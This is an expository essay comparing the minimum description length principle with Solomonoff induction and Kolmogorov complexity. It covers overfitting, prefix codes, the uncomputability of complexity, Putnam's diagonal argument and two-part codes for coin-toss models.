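# Description length as a computable form of Occam's razor, compared with Solomonoff's algorithmic complexity

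## Why is a preference for simplicity hard to build into a learner?

Occam's razor is the rule that, of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, one should prefer the simpler. Scientists often apply this rule informally, but a machine that learns from data can apply it only if simplicity is defined as a quantity the machine can calculate.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the complexity of a piece of data by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. No procedure can calculate that length for every piece of data. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, instead uses the length of a message that encodes the data, in a code fixed before anyone sees the data. A computer can often calculate this length.

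A learner that judges hypotheses only by how well they fit the data can choose one that is too complex, which is why it needs a measure of simplicity such as description length or algorithmic complexity. Suppose a quantity grows along a straight line, and we measure it at x = 1, 2, …, 10 with a little random noise in each reading. A line, which has two adjustable numbers, misses most of the points slightly. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten adjustable numbers and can fit the data better than the line, with no error at all, because some polynomial of degree n − 1 goes exactly through any n points, as Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

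Now ask both for a forecast at x = 11. The ten readings y₁ to y₁₀ already determine the polynomial's next value, which is

10y₁₀ − 45y₉ + 120y₈ − 210y₇ + 252y₆ − 210y₅ + 120y₄ − 45y₃ + 10y₂ − y₁.

An error of 0.1 in the sixth reading therefore moves the forecast by about 25. If the noise in each reading is independent and has standard deviation σ, the polynomial's forecast is typically off by about 430σ and the line's by about 0.7σ. The polynomial swings less between the data points than beyond them. This problem is called overfitting. The learner has fitted the noise along with the pattern, and new readings will have different noise.

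The line is not always the better choice. Ispány's teaching script, *Linear basis functions*, also uses ten points and a degree-nine polynomial, but draws the points from a sine wave, which no straight line can follow. Grünwald gives an example in which a line is too simple and a polynomial that fits perfectly is too complex, and he prefers a third-degree curve with small errors to both. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, review the evidence that large neural networks can predict well even when they fit every training example, which classical statistics gave no reason to expect.

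To choose the third-degree curve, a learner first needs a measure of simplicity that works for any pair of hypotheses, not only for two polynomials. It also needs a rule for how much misfit to accept for a given gain in simplicity, because the razor as usually worded only breaks ties, and real hypotheses seldom tie. The cubic, for example, fits better than the line and worse than the ninth-degree curve. In the classical theory that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, the learner minimises its training error plus a penalty that grows with the flexibility of the class of models it draws on. Finally, the learner has to search through the hypotheses. If they are strings of binary digits, there are 2^m of length m. At a hundred digits that is about 10³⁰, so a learner with a perfect measure and a perfect rule could still fail to find the hypothesis that scores best.

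### Counting words and counting parameters

The obvious measure of a hypothesis's simplicity in ordinary language is its number of words, but that number depends on the vocabulary. With the word "parabola", one can describe the path of a thrown ball very briefly; without it, one needs a sentence or two. Someone could also coin a word for the exact ninth-degree polynomial through ten data points, which would make that polynomial a one-word hypothesis.

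Allowing descriptions in unrestricted language can lead to contradiction, which is a worse defect than arbitrariness. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) recall the Richard-Berry paradox, which concerns "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words". That phrase has thirteen words, so if there is such a number, the phrase describes it in fewer than twenty. They conclude that one has to be careful about which descriptions to allow. In their set-up, the sender and receiver agree beforehand on a definite rule that turns each description into one object.

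Fixing the encoding rule beforehand stops people from coining convenient words after the fact, but it does not settle which rule to fix. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that one can always swap an encoding that makes a given hypothesis short for another that makes it long, so there is no fact about which individual hypotheses are simple that holds across encodings. Grünwald answers that the mature form of MDL prescribes a specific code. This answer works for some kinds of model, but not obviously for all.

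Statisticians more often count parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Two standard criteria, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), score a model by its misfit plus a penalty for each parameter. This works roughly as intended within a single family of models, such as the polynomials, but it can fail completely when comparing models from different families.

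Consider a rule that labels a number x plus or minus according to the sign of sin(wx). Its only parameter is the frequency w. Place n points at x = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/2ⁿ, and choose any labels for them whatsoever. Let bᵢ be 1 if the i-th label is minus and 0 if it is plus, and set

w = π(1 + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2ⁿbₙ).

At the j-th point, wx is this sum divided by 2ʲ. The terms from later labels are then even multiples of π, so they don't change the sine. The term from label j is bⱼπ, which flips the sign of the sine exactly when the label is minus. The earlier labels and the leading 1 together contribute an amount strictly between 0 and π, where the sine is positive, so every point gets its correct label. For example, the labels plus, minus, minus give w = 13π, and the sines at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 are 1, −0.71 and −0.92.

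The sine rule can therefore reproduce any labelling of any number of suitably placed points with its single parameter, w. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the sine family, from the work of the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, as one with infinite VC dimension. The rule "plus if x is greater than t" also has one parameter, but its VC dimension is 1, because it can never label the smaller of two points plus and the larger minus. Even the sine rule can't produce every labelling of every set of points. At x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, no value of w gives plus, plus, minus, plus. Its VC dimension is still infinite because, for every n, there is some set of n points on which it can produce every labelling.

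The trouble with the sine rule also turns up in ordinary science, in a milder form. Grünwald reports an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt with two models from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimulus. In Stevens' model, sensation grows as axᵇ, and in Fechner's as a ln(x + b), so each has two parameters. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from Fechner's model and fitted both models to each. Stevens' model fitted better in 67% of the trials, although it was the wrong one. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a similar failure in economics, where AIC and BIC give expected-utility theory and a rival theory of choice the same penalty. The rival is more flexible and can often fit noisy data from an expected-utility maximiser better than the true theory does. When it does, both criteria select the rival.

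The problem is easiest to see in an extreme case. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) presents a smooth function with a single parameter that can reproduce any dataset, including drawings of animals, small colour images and a recording of a voice that says "Hello world". Boué writes every value in the dataset in binary, joins the digits end to end, and uses the resulting string as the digits of the parameter. The function then shifts the digits along and reads off one value at a time. For fifty values at eight binary digits each, the parameter needs 400 digits, the same number needed to list the values. Boué states that the function learns nothing and should not be expected to make useful predictions.

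The frequency w in the sine rule also encodes the labels in a single number. In binary, w/π is the list of labels in reverse order followed by a 1, so n labels can take up to n + 1 digits. Both rules look simple when we count parameters, because each has only one, but counting digits shows that they are about as long as the data.

### Bits as a common currency

A bit is one binary digit. Measuring hypotheses and data in bits requires a code, a table that gives each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s, called its codeword. Suppose a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 01. Then 010 could mean "ab" or "ca". A prefix code avoids this ambiguity because no codeword is the beginning of another. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) gives the numbers 1 to 4 the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. Without any commas between codewords, a receiver who reads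 0111100 from the left can only split it as 0, 111, 10, 0, which is 1, 4, 2, 1.

Freedom from commas has a price, and the Kraft inequality states it exactly. If the codewords of a prefix code have lengths l₁, l₂, …, then

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1,

and conversely, for any lengths that satisfy the inequality, a prefix code with those lengths exists. To see why, imagine all infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Half of them begin with 0, a quarter with 10, and in general a share of 2^(−l) begins with any given codeword of length l. No string can begin with two codewords of a prefix code, because one of the two would then be the beginning of the other. The shares never overlap, and so they cannot add up to more than the whole. In the code for 1 to 4 they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which uses up everything. A short codeword is thus expensive. Whoever gives one message a single bit has spent half the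 budget, and all other messages have to share the rest.

Shares that never add up to more than 1 behave like probabilities, which links coding to statistics. Any prefix code gives a message with a codeword of length l the probability 2^(−l), with some probability left over if the shares add up to less than 1. Conversely, if a message has probability p, a code can give it a codeword of length −log₂ p, rounded up to a whole number. These lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality because each share is at most p and the probabilities add up to 1. A message of probability 1/8 gets 3 bits, and one of probability 1/1024 gets 10. Grünwald calls this correspondence the most important observation of his tutorial and adds that one may use the code that matches a distribution without believing that the data came from it.

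Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and tails with probability 0.1. The code length is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, for heads and −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits, for tails. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss. This average is the coin's entropy, a quantity Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit per toss.

No message can be 0.15 binary digits long, but the fraction makes sense when many tosses are coded together. Coding two tosses at a time, with codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits for the four outcomes from most to least likely, already lowers the average from 1 bit per toss to about 0.65. By Shannon's coding theorem, as Grünwald and Vitányi state it, the best prefix code for a longer block has an average length between the block's entropy and that entropy plus one bit. A thousand tosses of this coin therefore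 need about 470 bits on average.

A code that matches the true probabilities has the shortest average length. A code designed for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 uses about 1.74 bits per toss on a fair coin, where 1 bit would be enough.

Measuring both in bits fixes the trade-off between the simplicity of a hypothesis and its fit to the data. The prior of a hypothesis is the probability one assigns it before seeing the data, and its likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. Stating the hypothesis takes −log₂ of the prior in bits, and stating the data with its help takes −log₂ of the likelihood. The earliest form of MDL, the two-part code, adds these two lengths. Making the hypothesis one bit longer is therefore justified if it at least doubles the likelihood.

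Suppose twenty tosses of a coin give seventeen heads. Encoding the tosses takes 20 bits under the hypothesis "the coin is fair" and about 12.5 bits under "heads has probability 0.9". The biased hypothesis therefore gives a shorter total description if stating it takes at most 7 more bits than stating the fair one.

The same sum rules out the ninth-degree polynomial. Grünwald turns a curve into a probability distribution by assuming that readings scatter around it with normally distributed noise. A reading one standard deviation from the curve then takes about 0.72 bits more to describe than a reading on it, and the extra length grows with the square of the distance. If the truth is a line, the misses of the best-fitting line through ten points add about 5.8 bits in total, on average, which is all that a perfect fit can save. The polynomial has eight more coefficients, so the learner would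 have to state each in less than one bit, which is too few to specify a curve through ten given points. If the truth had been a sine wave, the line's misses would have been larger, and a few more coefficients might well have saved more bits than they took to state.

All of this depends on fixing the code before looking at the data. Grünwald remarks that someone who has already seen the data can always design a code that gives it the codeword 1. A code fixed in advance rarely shortens random data by much, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and far fewer short codewords. The chance that it shortens the result of n fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

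### The entropy of a source and the complexity of a string

Entropy belongs to a source, that is, to a distribution over possible messages. It is silent about any particular message. Here are two strings of 64 bits, with spaces only for the eye:

0101010101010101 0101010101010101 0101010101010101 0101010101010101

0111010011010010 0110101011101011 1011000101100010 1101000111001011

If the source is a fair coin, every 64-bit string has probability 2^(−64) and takes 64 bits in the matching code, whether it is "01" repeated thirty-two times or has no evident pattern. Code length can also fall arbitrarily far below a message's complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi observe that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is an enormously intricate text. Kolmogorov had already written that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but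 that it is unclear how they would apply to the information in a novel.

His alternative was to ask for a program, a list of instructions so explicit that a machine can carry it out without help. The length of the shortest program that prints a string and then stops is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. In Python, `print("01"*32)` produces the first string in 14 characters. The natural program for the second string quotes it in full and is 73 characters long. Repeating "01" thirty-two million times would add only six characters to the first program, while an irregular string of that length would need a program about as long as itself.

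The example also shows that description length still depends on the choice of code. At eight bits per character, the 14-character program takes 112 bits, more than the 64 bits it prints, so for data this short the quirks of Python affect the length more than the pattern in the string does.

Measuring simplicity in bits also doesn't shorten the search. The search is manageable for polynomials, because least squares calculates the best coefficients for each degree directly, and ten points leave only ten degrees to try. But polynomials are a poor language for data. A polynomial that runs through 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for 64 steps has to turn around at nearly every step and needs about as many coefficients as there are digits, while a program can capture the pattern in one line. The ideal place to look for the simplest hypothesis would be a language that can express every regularity a machine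 could follow. The straightforward way to search such a language is to run every program in order of length until one prints the data, but some of those programs never stop.

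## What is Solomonoff's ideal, and why can it not be computed?

Solomonoff's ideal is a method of predicting how data will continue from all the programs that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It would learn to predict any sequence that a program can generate, and the number of mistakes it made would be at most about the length of that program. No computer can carry it out, even with unlimited time and memory, because every predictor that a computer can run fails on some sequence that a computer can generate.

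### The shortest program and the choice of machine

In this theory, a program is a finite string of 0s and 1s that the reference machine executes. The machine either stops with an output or runs forever. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes the machine output x and stop. The programs that stop form a prefix code, so the machine needs no marker to find where one ends.

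Every string x has a program that quotes it in full. If x has n bits, this program needs n bits for the string, about 2 log₂ n bits for its length, and a fixed number of bits for the print instruction, so K(x) can exceed n only slightly. Short programs are as scarce as short codewords, so most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that at most a fraction 2^(−c) of n-bit strings have a complexity below n − c.

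The value of K(x) depends on the reference machine, just as the length of a program depends on the language one writes it in. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Let U and V be two reference machines. Someone can write an interpreter for V's programs that runs on U. This is a string v such that U, when it reads v followed by any program p for V, produces exactly what V produces from p alone. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then v followed by p is a program for x on U. There may be a shorter one, so

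K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length of v.

An interpreter that runs U's programs on V gives the same inequality with the machines swapped. The two complexities of x therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on x.

The proof needs an interpreter that leaves V's programs unchanged. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a machine that runs U's program q only when its input is q written twice. This machine can do everything U can, but each program is twice as long, so every complexity doubles and no constant bounds the difference. A reference machine must be able to run any other machine's programs with only a fixed prefix added, which Vitányi calls optimality.

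A 100,000-bit interpreter adds at most 0.01% to a complexity of a billion bits, but it can be far larger than the complexity of a 64-bit string. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to give practically the same value for the text of *War and Peace*. However, Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the values can differ by any amount if the machines are chosen after the text is fixed.

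### Weighing all programs together

Solomonoff wanted to predict how a sequence continues, such as a weather record with 1 for each rainy day and 0 for each dry one. Such a sequence has no last digit, so the programs that generate it don't have to stop. They run on a variant of the reference machine, called a monotone machine, which reads its input and writes its output one digit at a time and can't erase what it has written.

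Now let coin flips supply the input. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. The flips begin with a given program p of length |p| with probability 2^(−|p|), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. To avoid counting the same flips twice, one leaves out any program that merely adds digits to the end of another program in the sum.

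*Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) uses the example of a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin produces this string with probability 2^(−100), but most people would suspect that a simple process produced it. If a program that prints 1s forever takes 20 bits, then M gives the string a probability of at least 2^(−20), which is about 10²⁴ times as large.

To predict the next digit, one divides:

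M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 is x followed by a 1. In terms of programs, this means discarding every program whose output disagrees with the data, keeping the weights of the others, and asking what share of the remaining weight goes on to print a 1.

The mixture can give a different answer from the single shortest program that fits. Suppose the shortest one has 10 bits and prints a 0 next, while twelve others have 13 bits each and print a 1. The shortest program has a weight of 8/8192 and each of the others 1/8192. A learner that followed only the shortest program would predict 0 with certainty, but the mixture gives 1 a probability of 12/20, or 0.6. Hutter and colleagues trace the mixture to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data and to Occam's razor, which favours the simpler ones.

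The total weight is still closely related to the shortest program. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made Solomonoff's theory rigorous. One of his theorems implies that, for complete strings and programs that stop, the shortest program carries at least a fixed share of the total weight, whatever the string. Sterkenburg notes that no such constant exists for the beginnings of growing sequences, although the two measures stay close there too. Even when the shortest program carries a large share, it may not determine the prediction. In the example, the 10-bit program carries 40% of the weight, but the others together outweigh it.

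M can also handle chance, even though each program with its input produces only one output. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, a program for a thousand tosses can consist of a decoder for the code that matches the coin, followed by the codeword for the tosses that occurred. If random digits replace the codeword, the machine prints heads with probability 0.9. In the same way, M includes every probability distribution that a computer can calculate.

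*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) defines M as a weighted sum of distributions. Each distribution ν has the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that calculates ν's probabilities. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Suppose the data come from a source μ that is computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of any finite beginning to any accuracy. Since μ is one of the distributions in the sum,

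M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

for every string x. In code lengths, −log₂ M(x) is at most −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ). A code that matches M therefore needs at most K(μ) bits more than the code that matches the true source, however long the data become. This is also roughly what it would take to state the source first and then encode the data with its help.

Solomonoff proved his convergence theorem in 1978, fourteen years after he proposed the method. At each step, take the probability that M gives to each possible next digit, subtract the true probability, square the difference and add the results. The theorem bounds the expected total over the whole infinite sequence:

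Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The proof uses the extra code length, which is the sum of the extra lengths at each step and is at most K(μ) bits on any sequence. In natural-logarithm units, the expected extra length at each step is at least the expected squared error at that step, so adding up the steps gives the bound. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, converts bits into those units. Hutter and colleagues count the error for only one of the two digits, so their bound is half as large.

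If the source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the expected total is at most 693. An error of more than 0.1 in the probability of a 1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so such errors occur on average at most about 69,000 times in an infinite sequence. The theorem doesn't determine when they occur. Chernov and colleagues note that this limitation comes with generality, since for simple classes of sources the typical error after n observations is of the order of 1/√n, whereas for M there is no useful bound at any particular time.

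The result is easier to see if μ generates a single sequence. Each time M gives the next digit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability M gives the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability can't fall below 2^(−K(μ)), so this can happen at most K(μ) times. Chernov and colleagues remark that one can't expect a better bound with binary digits, because each step reveals at most one bit about the source.

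When a source is random, even someone who knows μ makes mistakes. If that person expects to make E mistakes, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term of order √E, as Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

The bound can be far too pessimistic. Chernov and colleagues imagine a sequence that repeats one patternless picture, 512 by 512 pixels in 24-bit colour. The sequence's complexity, and therefore the bound on errors, is about 6.3 million bits, although anyone who has seen the picture a few times would expect it again. Chernov and colleagues prove another bound that takes past observations into account. After the first picture, the source has almost no remaining complexity, so this bound on all future errors shrinks to a small constant.

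Everything here assumes that the source is computable. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the computable sources include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg answers that this amounts to assuming that nature is computable, which is hard to evaluate. It is still an assumption about the world, though a much weaker one than those of ordinary statistics, such as that readings scatter normally around a line.

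The predictions also converge only with probability 1. Chernov and colleagues mention that M's predictions can oscillate around the true probabilities for ever on some individual sequences that meet a strict mathematical standard of randomness for μ. Together, these sequences have probability zero under μ.

### Why no program can calculate K

Suppose a program could calculate K(x) for every string x. One could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order, shortest first, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than n. Such a string exists for every n, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one string.

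Suppose the calculator and the search together take 10,000 bits, and n is one million. A million has 20 binary digits, and encoding it so that the program can tell where it ends takes about 40 bits. The second program is then about 10,040 bits long, yet it prints a string that has no program of a million bits or fewer. This is a contradiction, so the calculator can't exist. The same contradiction arises for a longer calculator if n is large enough, because the length of the second program grows only with the logarithm of n.

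The argument closely follows the Richard-Berry paradox, but every term in it has an exact meaning, so the contradiction disproves the assumption that a program can calculate K. Kolmogorov stated in 1965 that his function was uncomputable but gave no proof. Vitányi believes that Zvonkin and Levin may have published the first proof, in 1970.

Vitányi proves a stronger theorem. A program that never outputs a wrong complexity can output the complexity of only finitely many strings, even if it is allowed to run forever on the rest. If it succeeded for infinitely many, restricting the search to those strings would produce the same contradiction.

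The same limit applies to mathematical proof. Gregory Chaitin considered a formal theory, a set of axioms and rules from which a program can list all the theorems. Suppose the program lists theorems until it finds one stating that K(x) is greater than n for some string x, and then prints x. If all the theorems are true, n can't be much larger than the length of this program. As *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* explains, the theory therefore can't prove that any string is much more complex than the theory itself. Nearly all long strings are this complex, so a billion coin flips will almost certainly produce one, but no one can prove that it is this complex from axioms that fit on a few pages.

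### Approaching K from above

Upper bounds on K(x) are easy to find, because the length of any program that prints x is one. A computer can also improve them. It starts with the length of a program that contains x verbatim and prints it. Then it runs every program of that length or less for one step, then two, then three, and so on. Whenever a shorter program stops with the output x, the bound drops to that program's length. Because each round has a step limit, programs that never stop can't block the others.

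The bound never rises, and it reaches K(x) after finitely many steps because the shortest program for x eventually halts. A function that we can approximate from above in this way is called upper semicomputable.

It is hard to know when the bound has reached K(x), because at any moment some shorter programs are still running, and each may print x later or run for ever. A string can look patternless for a billion steps because the only short program that prints it needs more than a billion. No test can always determine whether the bound has reached K(x), since we could then compute K(x) by repeating the test until it succeeded. Vitányi also shows that for any number of steps and any margin of error, the bound is still too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings.

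No program can produce lower bounds that rise to K(x) for every x. If one could, a computer could run it alongside the search for upper bounds until both reached the same whole number, which would be K(x).

Knowing a string x can also be of little help in finding K(x). If x is n bits long, K(x) is at most roughly n, so writing it down takes about log₂ n bits. Vitányi cites a proof that at every length there are strings for which a program given x still needs about log₂ n more bits to produce K(x), nearly as many as it would need without x.

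Vitányi also reports that, surprisingly, a computer can produce a fairly short list of programs that is certain to include one whose length is within a constant number of bits of the shortest program for x. The list needs to grow only with the square of the length of x. But no general procedure can pick out the right entry, since some programs on the list may never stop.

### Why every computable predictor fails somewhere

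In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument showing that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, even if it avoids computing K. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define, once and for all, how strongly given evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg sets out a simplified form of the argument in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

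For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a computable sequence that the predictor cannot compress. Each digit of this sequence is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the actual next digit a probability above 0.5, so it uses at least one bit per digit. The sequence is computable because a short program that contains the predictor can run it at each step to generate the next digit.

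Laplace's rule of succession is a simple test case. Under this rule, after k ones in n digits, the probability that the next digit is 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is 1/2 at the start, so the construction writes a 1. The probability is then 2/3, so the next digit is 0. That returns the probability to 1/2, so the next digit is 1. The resulting sequence, 101010…, defeats Laplace's rule despite having an obvious pattern. A predictor that detected alternating digits would learn this sequence, but the same construction would produce another one to defeat it.

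Carnap argued in his defence that a scientific predictor need not learn every computable pattern. He would consider only laws in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. This excludes Putnam's example of a sequence in which every prime-numbered position is red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, but Putnam thought existing scientific methods could still establish it. Putnam's argument does not undermine Carnap's programme if Carnap is right, but a predictor restricted in this way is not universal.

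Putnam also believed that another method avoided the problem. Scientists add hypotheses to a list, and the method predicts with the first one that agrees with all the data so far. If the true hypothesis ever appears on the list, the method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg, drawing on earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, objects that the method needs someone to supply the list. If a program supplied it, the method would be a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction would produce a sequence that it fails to predict. A list of every computable hypothesis must therefore be uncomputable, and Carnap's approach could do equally well if given such a list.

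Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument no program can calculate its predictions. Leike and Hutter derive a contradiction from assuming that a program could. That program could be used to compute the sequence that defeats M. The value of M would then at least halve with each digit and approach zero, but for a computable sequence it can never fall below the fixed positive value 2^(−K(μ)).

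### Approximating the universal prior and its predictions

A mixture of all computable distributions and nothing else would also learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff also considered this mixture and knew it was uncomputable. No program can list the distributions in it, because that would require finding out which programs never stop producing digits. The universal prior avoids this by including every program, even those that print a few digits and then keep running without printing more. M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), because some of the weight belongs to programs that print x and nothing after it. Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure.

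A computer can approximate M(x) from below by listing all programs and running them in parallel. Once a program p has output a string that begins with x, the computer adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). A function that can be approximated this way is called lower semicomputable. As with K, nobody can tell how close the approximation is to the true value.

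A prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, M(x1) and M(x), and a ratio can fall while both of its parts rise. Suppose that programs with a total weight of 0.04 have printed x, and half of this weight has gone on to print a 1. The estimate for M(1 | x) is then 0.5. Next, a program of weight 0.01 prints x followed by a 0, which lowers the estimate to 0.4. Another program of the same weight then prints x followed by a 1, which raises it back to 0.5. If the estimate never changes again, 0.5 is the correct value, and the second estimate was worse than the first although it took more computation.

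This shows only that the obvious procedure is unsteady. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no procedure can approach the predictions steadily from below, and their results also rule out a steady approach from above. Sterkenburg used Putnam's idea to find a shorter proof of the first result.

Suppose a program could produce rising lower bounds that tend to M's probability for the next digit. The sequence 111… is computable, so M's probability for another 1 tends to 1 as the run of 1s gets longer. The program can therefore work on runs of every length in parallel until, for one of them, its lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeds 0.5. The true probability is at least as high as any lower bound on it, so no later calculation can reverse this result. We then write down that run of 1s, followed by a 0.

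The sequence so far, followed by endless 1s, is also computable, so M's probability for a 1 must rise above 0.5 again. The search must find a place where it does, and we write another 0 there. Repeating this forever produces a sequence with infinitely many 0s, at each of which M gave a 1 a probability above 0.5. The sequence is computable because every search ends, but M's predictions fail to converge on it. This contradicts the convergence theorem, so the lower bounds can't exist.

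Solomonoff's predictions are still limit-computable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right prediction, but that an estimate need not be closer than the one before it. The proof doesn't apply to such estimates because an estimate of 0.6 may later fall to 0.3, so no single estimate determines where to write the 0.

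Repairing the missing weight doesn't make the prior easier to compute. One can rescale M at each step so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1, but Leike and Hutter show that the rescaled prior is only limit-computable, so it can no longer be approximated steadily from below. Another option is to remove all programs that eventually stop producing digits. For some reference machines, the resulting prior isn't even limit-computable, which means no algorithm can produce approximations that converge to it for every string.

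Leike and Hutter regard limit-computability as a minimum requirement for a theoretical ideal, because an ordinary computer can then at least approximate it. Sterkenburg doubts that this is much of a gain. Anyone who needs a forecast for tomorrow has to stop the calculation at some point and use the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which it fails. If no program can make that decision, the method is still not computable. In practice, people usually cut off every program after a fixed number of steps, which is an example of the first case. Allowing more steps changes the sequence on which the predictor fails, but there is always one.

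## How does minimum description length replace the shortest program?

Minimum description length (MDL) replaces the language of all programs with a much smaller one. A statistician chooses a family of models, such as all biased coins or all polynomials, and fixes a code for it in advance. A computer can then often find the shortest description, because the code contains no programs that might run forever.

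Grünwald describes practical MDL as a scaled-down form of Solomonoff's approach. The code must be narrow enough that a computer can always find the length of the shortest description, but broad enough to compress many of the sequences that look regular to us. Chris Wallace and David Boulton took this approach in 1968, in a method for sorting objects into classes, and Jorma Rissanen took it in 1978. According to Grünwald, Wallace did not know of Kolmogorov complexity when he developed his ideas. Rissanen drew on Kolmogorov's 1965 paper and Akaike's work on AIC, but did not know of Solomonoff's 1964 paper, which already contained suggestions for a practical version.

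### The two-part code

Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses. A hypothesis H is one fully specified source, such as a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. A model is a set of hypotheses of the same form, such as all coins whose tosses are independent. MDL selects the H with the shortest two-part code, which means minimising

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D | H) is −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the data D.

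*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* studies the ideal version of this sum, in which the first part is the shortest program for a model M. The length of that program, K(M), is uncomputable. Grünwald and Vitányi write that Rissanen used Kolmogorov complexity as an informal starting point. He measured the first part by its length in an agreed code instead of by K(M).

If H is the fair coin, each toss takes 1 bit and the data take 1,000 bits. If H gives heads a probability of 0.7, each head takes 0.515 bits and each tail 1.737, so the data take 881.3 bits. No other probability encodes the data in fewer bits. But the receiver needs the number 0.7 to decode the data, so the sender has to state that number too, and its precision matters.

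The number of heads can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so stating the observed frequency exactly takes log₂ 1001, or about 10 bits. A lower precision gives a shorter total. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, treats the precision of each parameter as one more quantity to optimise. Suppose the sender and receiver agree on evenly spaced values at a distance δ from each other. Stating one of them takes about log₂(1/δ) bits. If the stated value misses the observed frequency θ by a distance d, the description of n tosses grows by about

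n d² / (2θ(1 − θ) ln 2) bits.

For the 1,000 tosses, averaging this loss over all rounding errors from −δ/2 to δ/2 gives:

| Spacing δ | Bits to state the value | Average bits lost by rounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | about 12 | about 14 |

Halving the spacing adds one bit to the statement and removes three quarters of the rounding loss. The total is smallest when δ = √(12θ(1 − θ)/n), which is about 0.05 here. The best spacing is proportional to 1/√n, so the parameter needs about log₂ √n bits, or ½ log₂ n. That is 4.98 bits for 1,000 tosses, and justifying one more bit takes four times as many tosses. Chance alone typically moves the frequency of heads in 1,000 tosses by about 0.014, so further digits would mostly describe random variation in this sample.

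The fitted coin therefore takes about 881 + 5 = 886 bits, which is 114 fewer than the fair coin. With 510 heads, the best biased coin saves only 0.3 bits on the data, less than the 5 bits it adds, so MDL keeps the fair coin. The biased coin gives a shorter total only with at least 542 heads or at most 458.

A model with memory lets the probability of heads depend on the previous toss. It has two parameters, one for tosses that follow a head and one for tosses that follow a tail, so it takes about 5 bits more to describe than the model without memory. Suppose heads followed 500 of the 700 heads and 200 of the 300 tails, ignoring a small correction for the first toss. The fitted probabilities are then 0.714 and 0.667, which shorten the description of the data by only 1.6 bits, so MDL selects the model without memory. If heads had followed 510 of the heads and 190 of the tails, the description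 of the data would have been 6.4 bits shorter, and MDL would have selected the model with memory.

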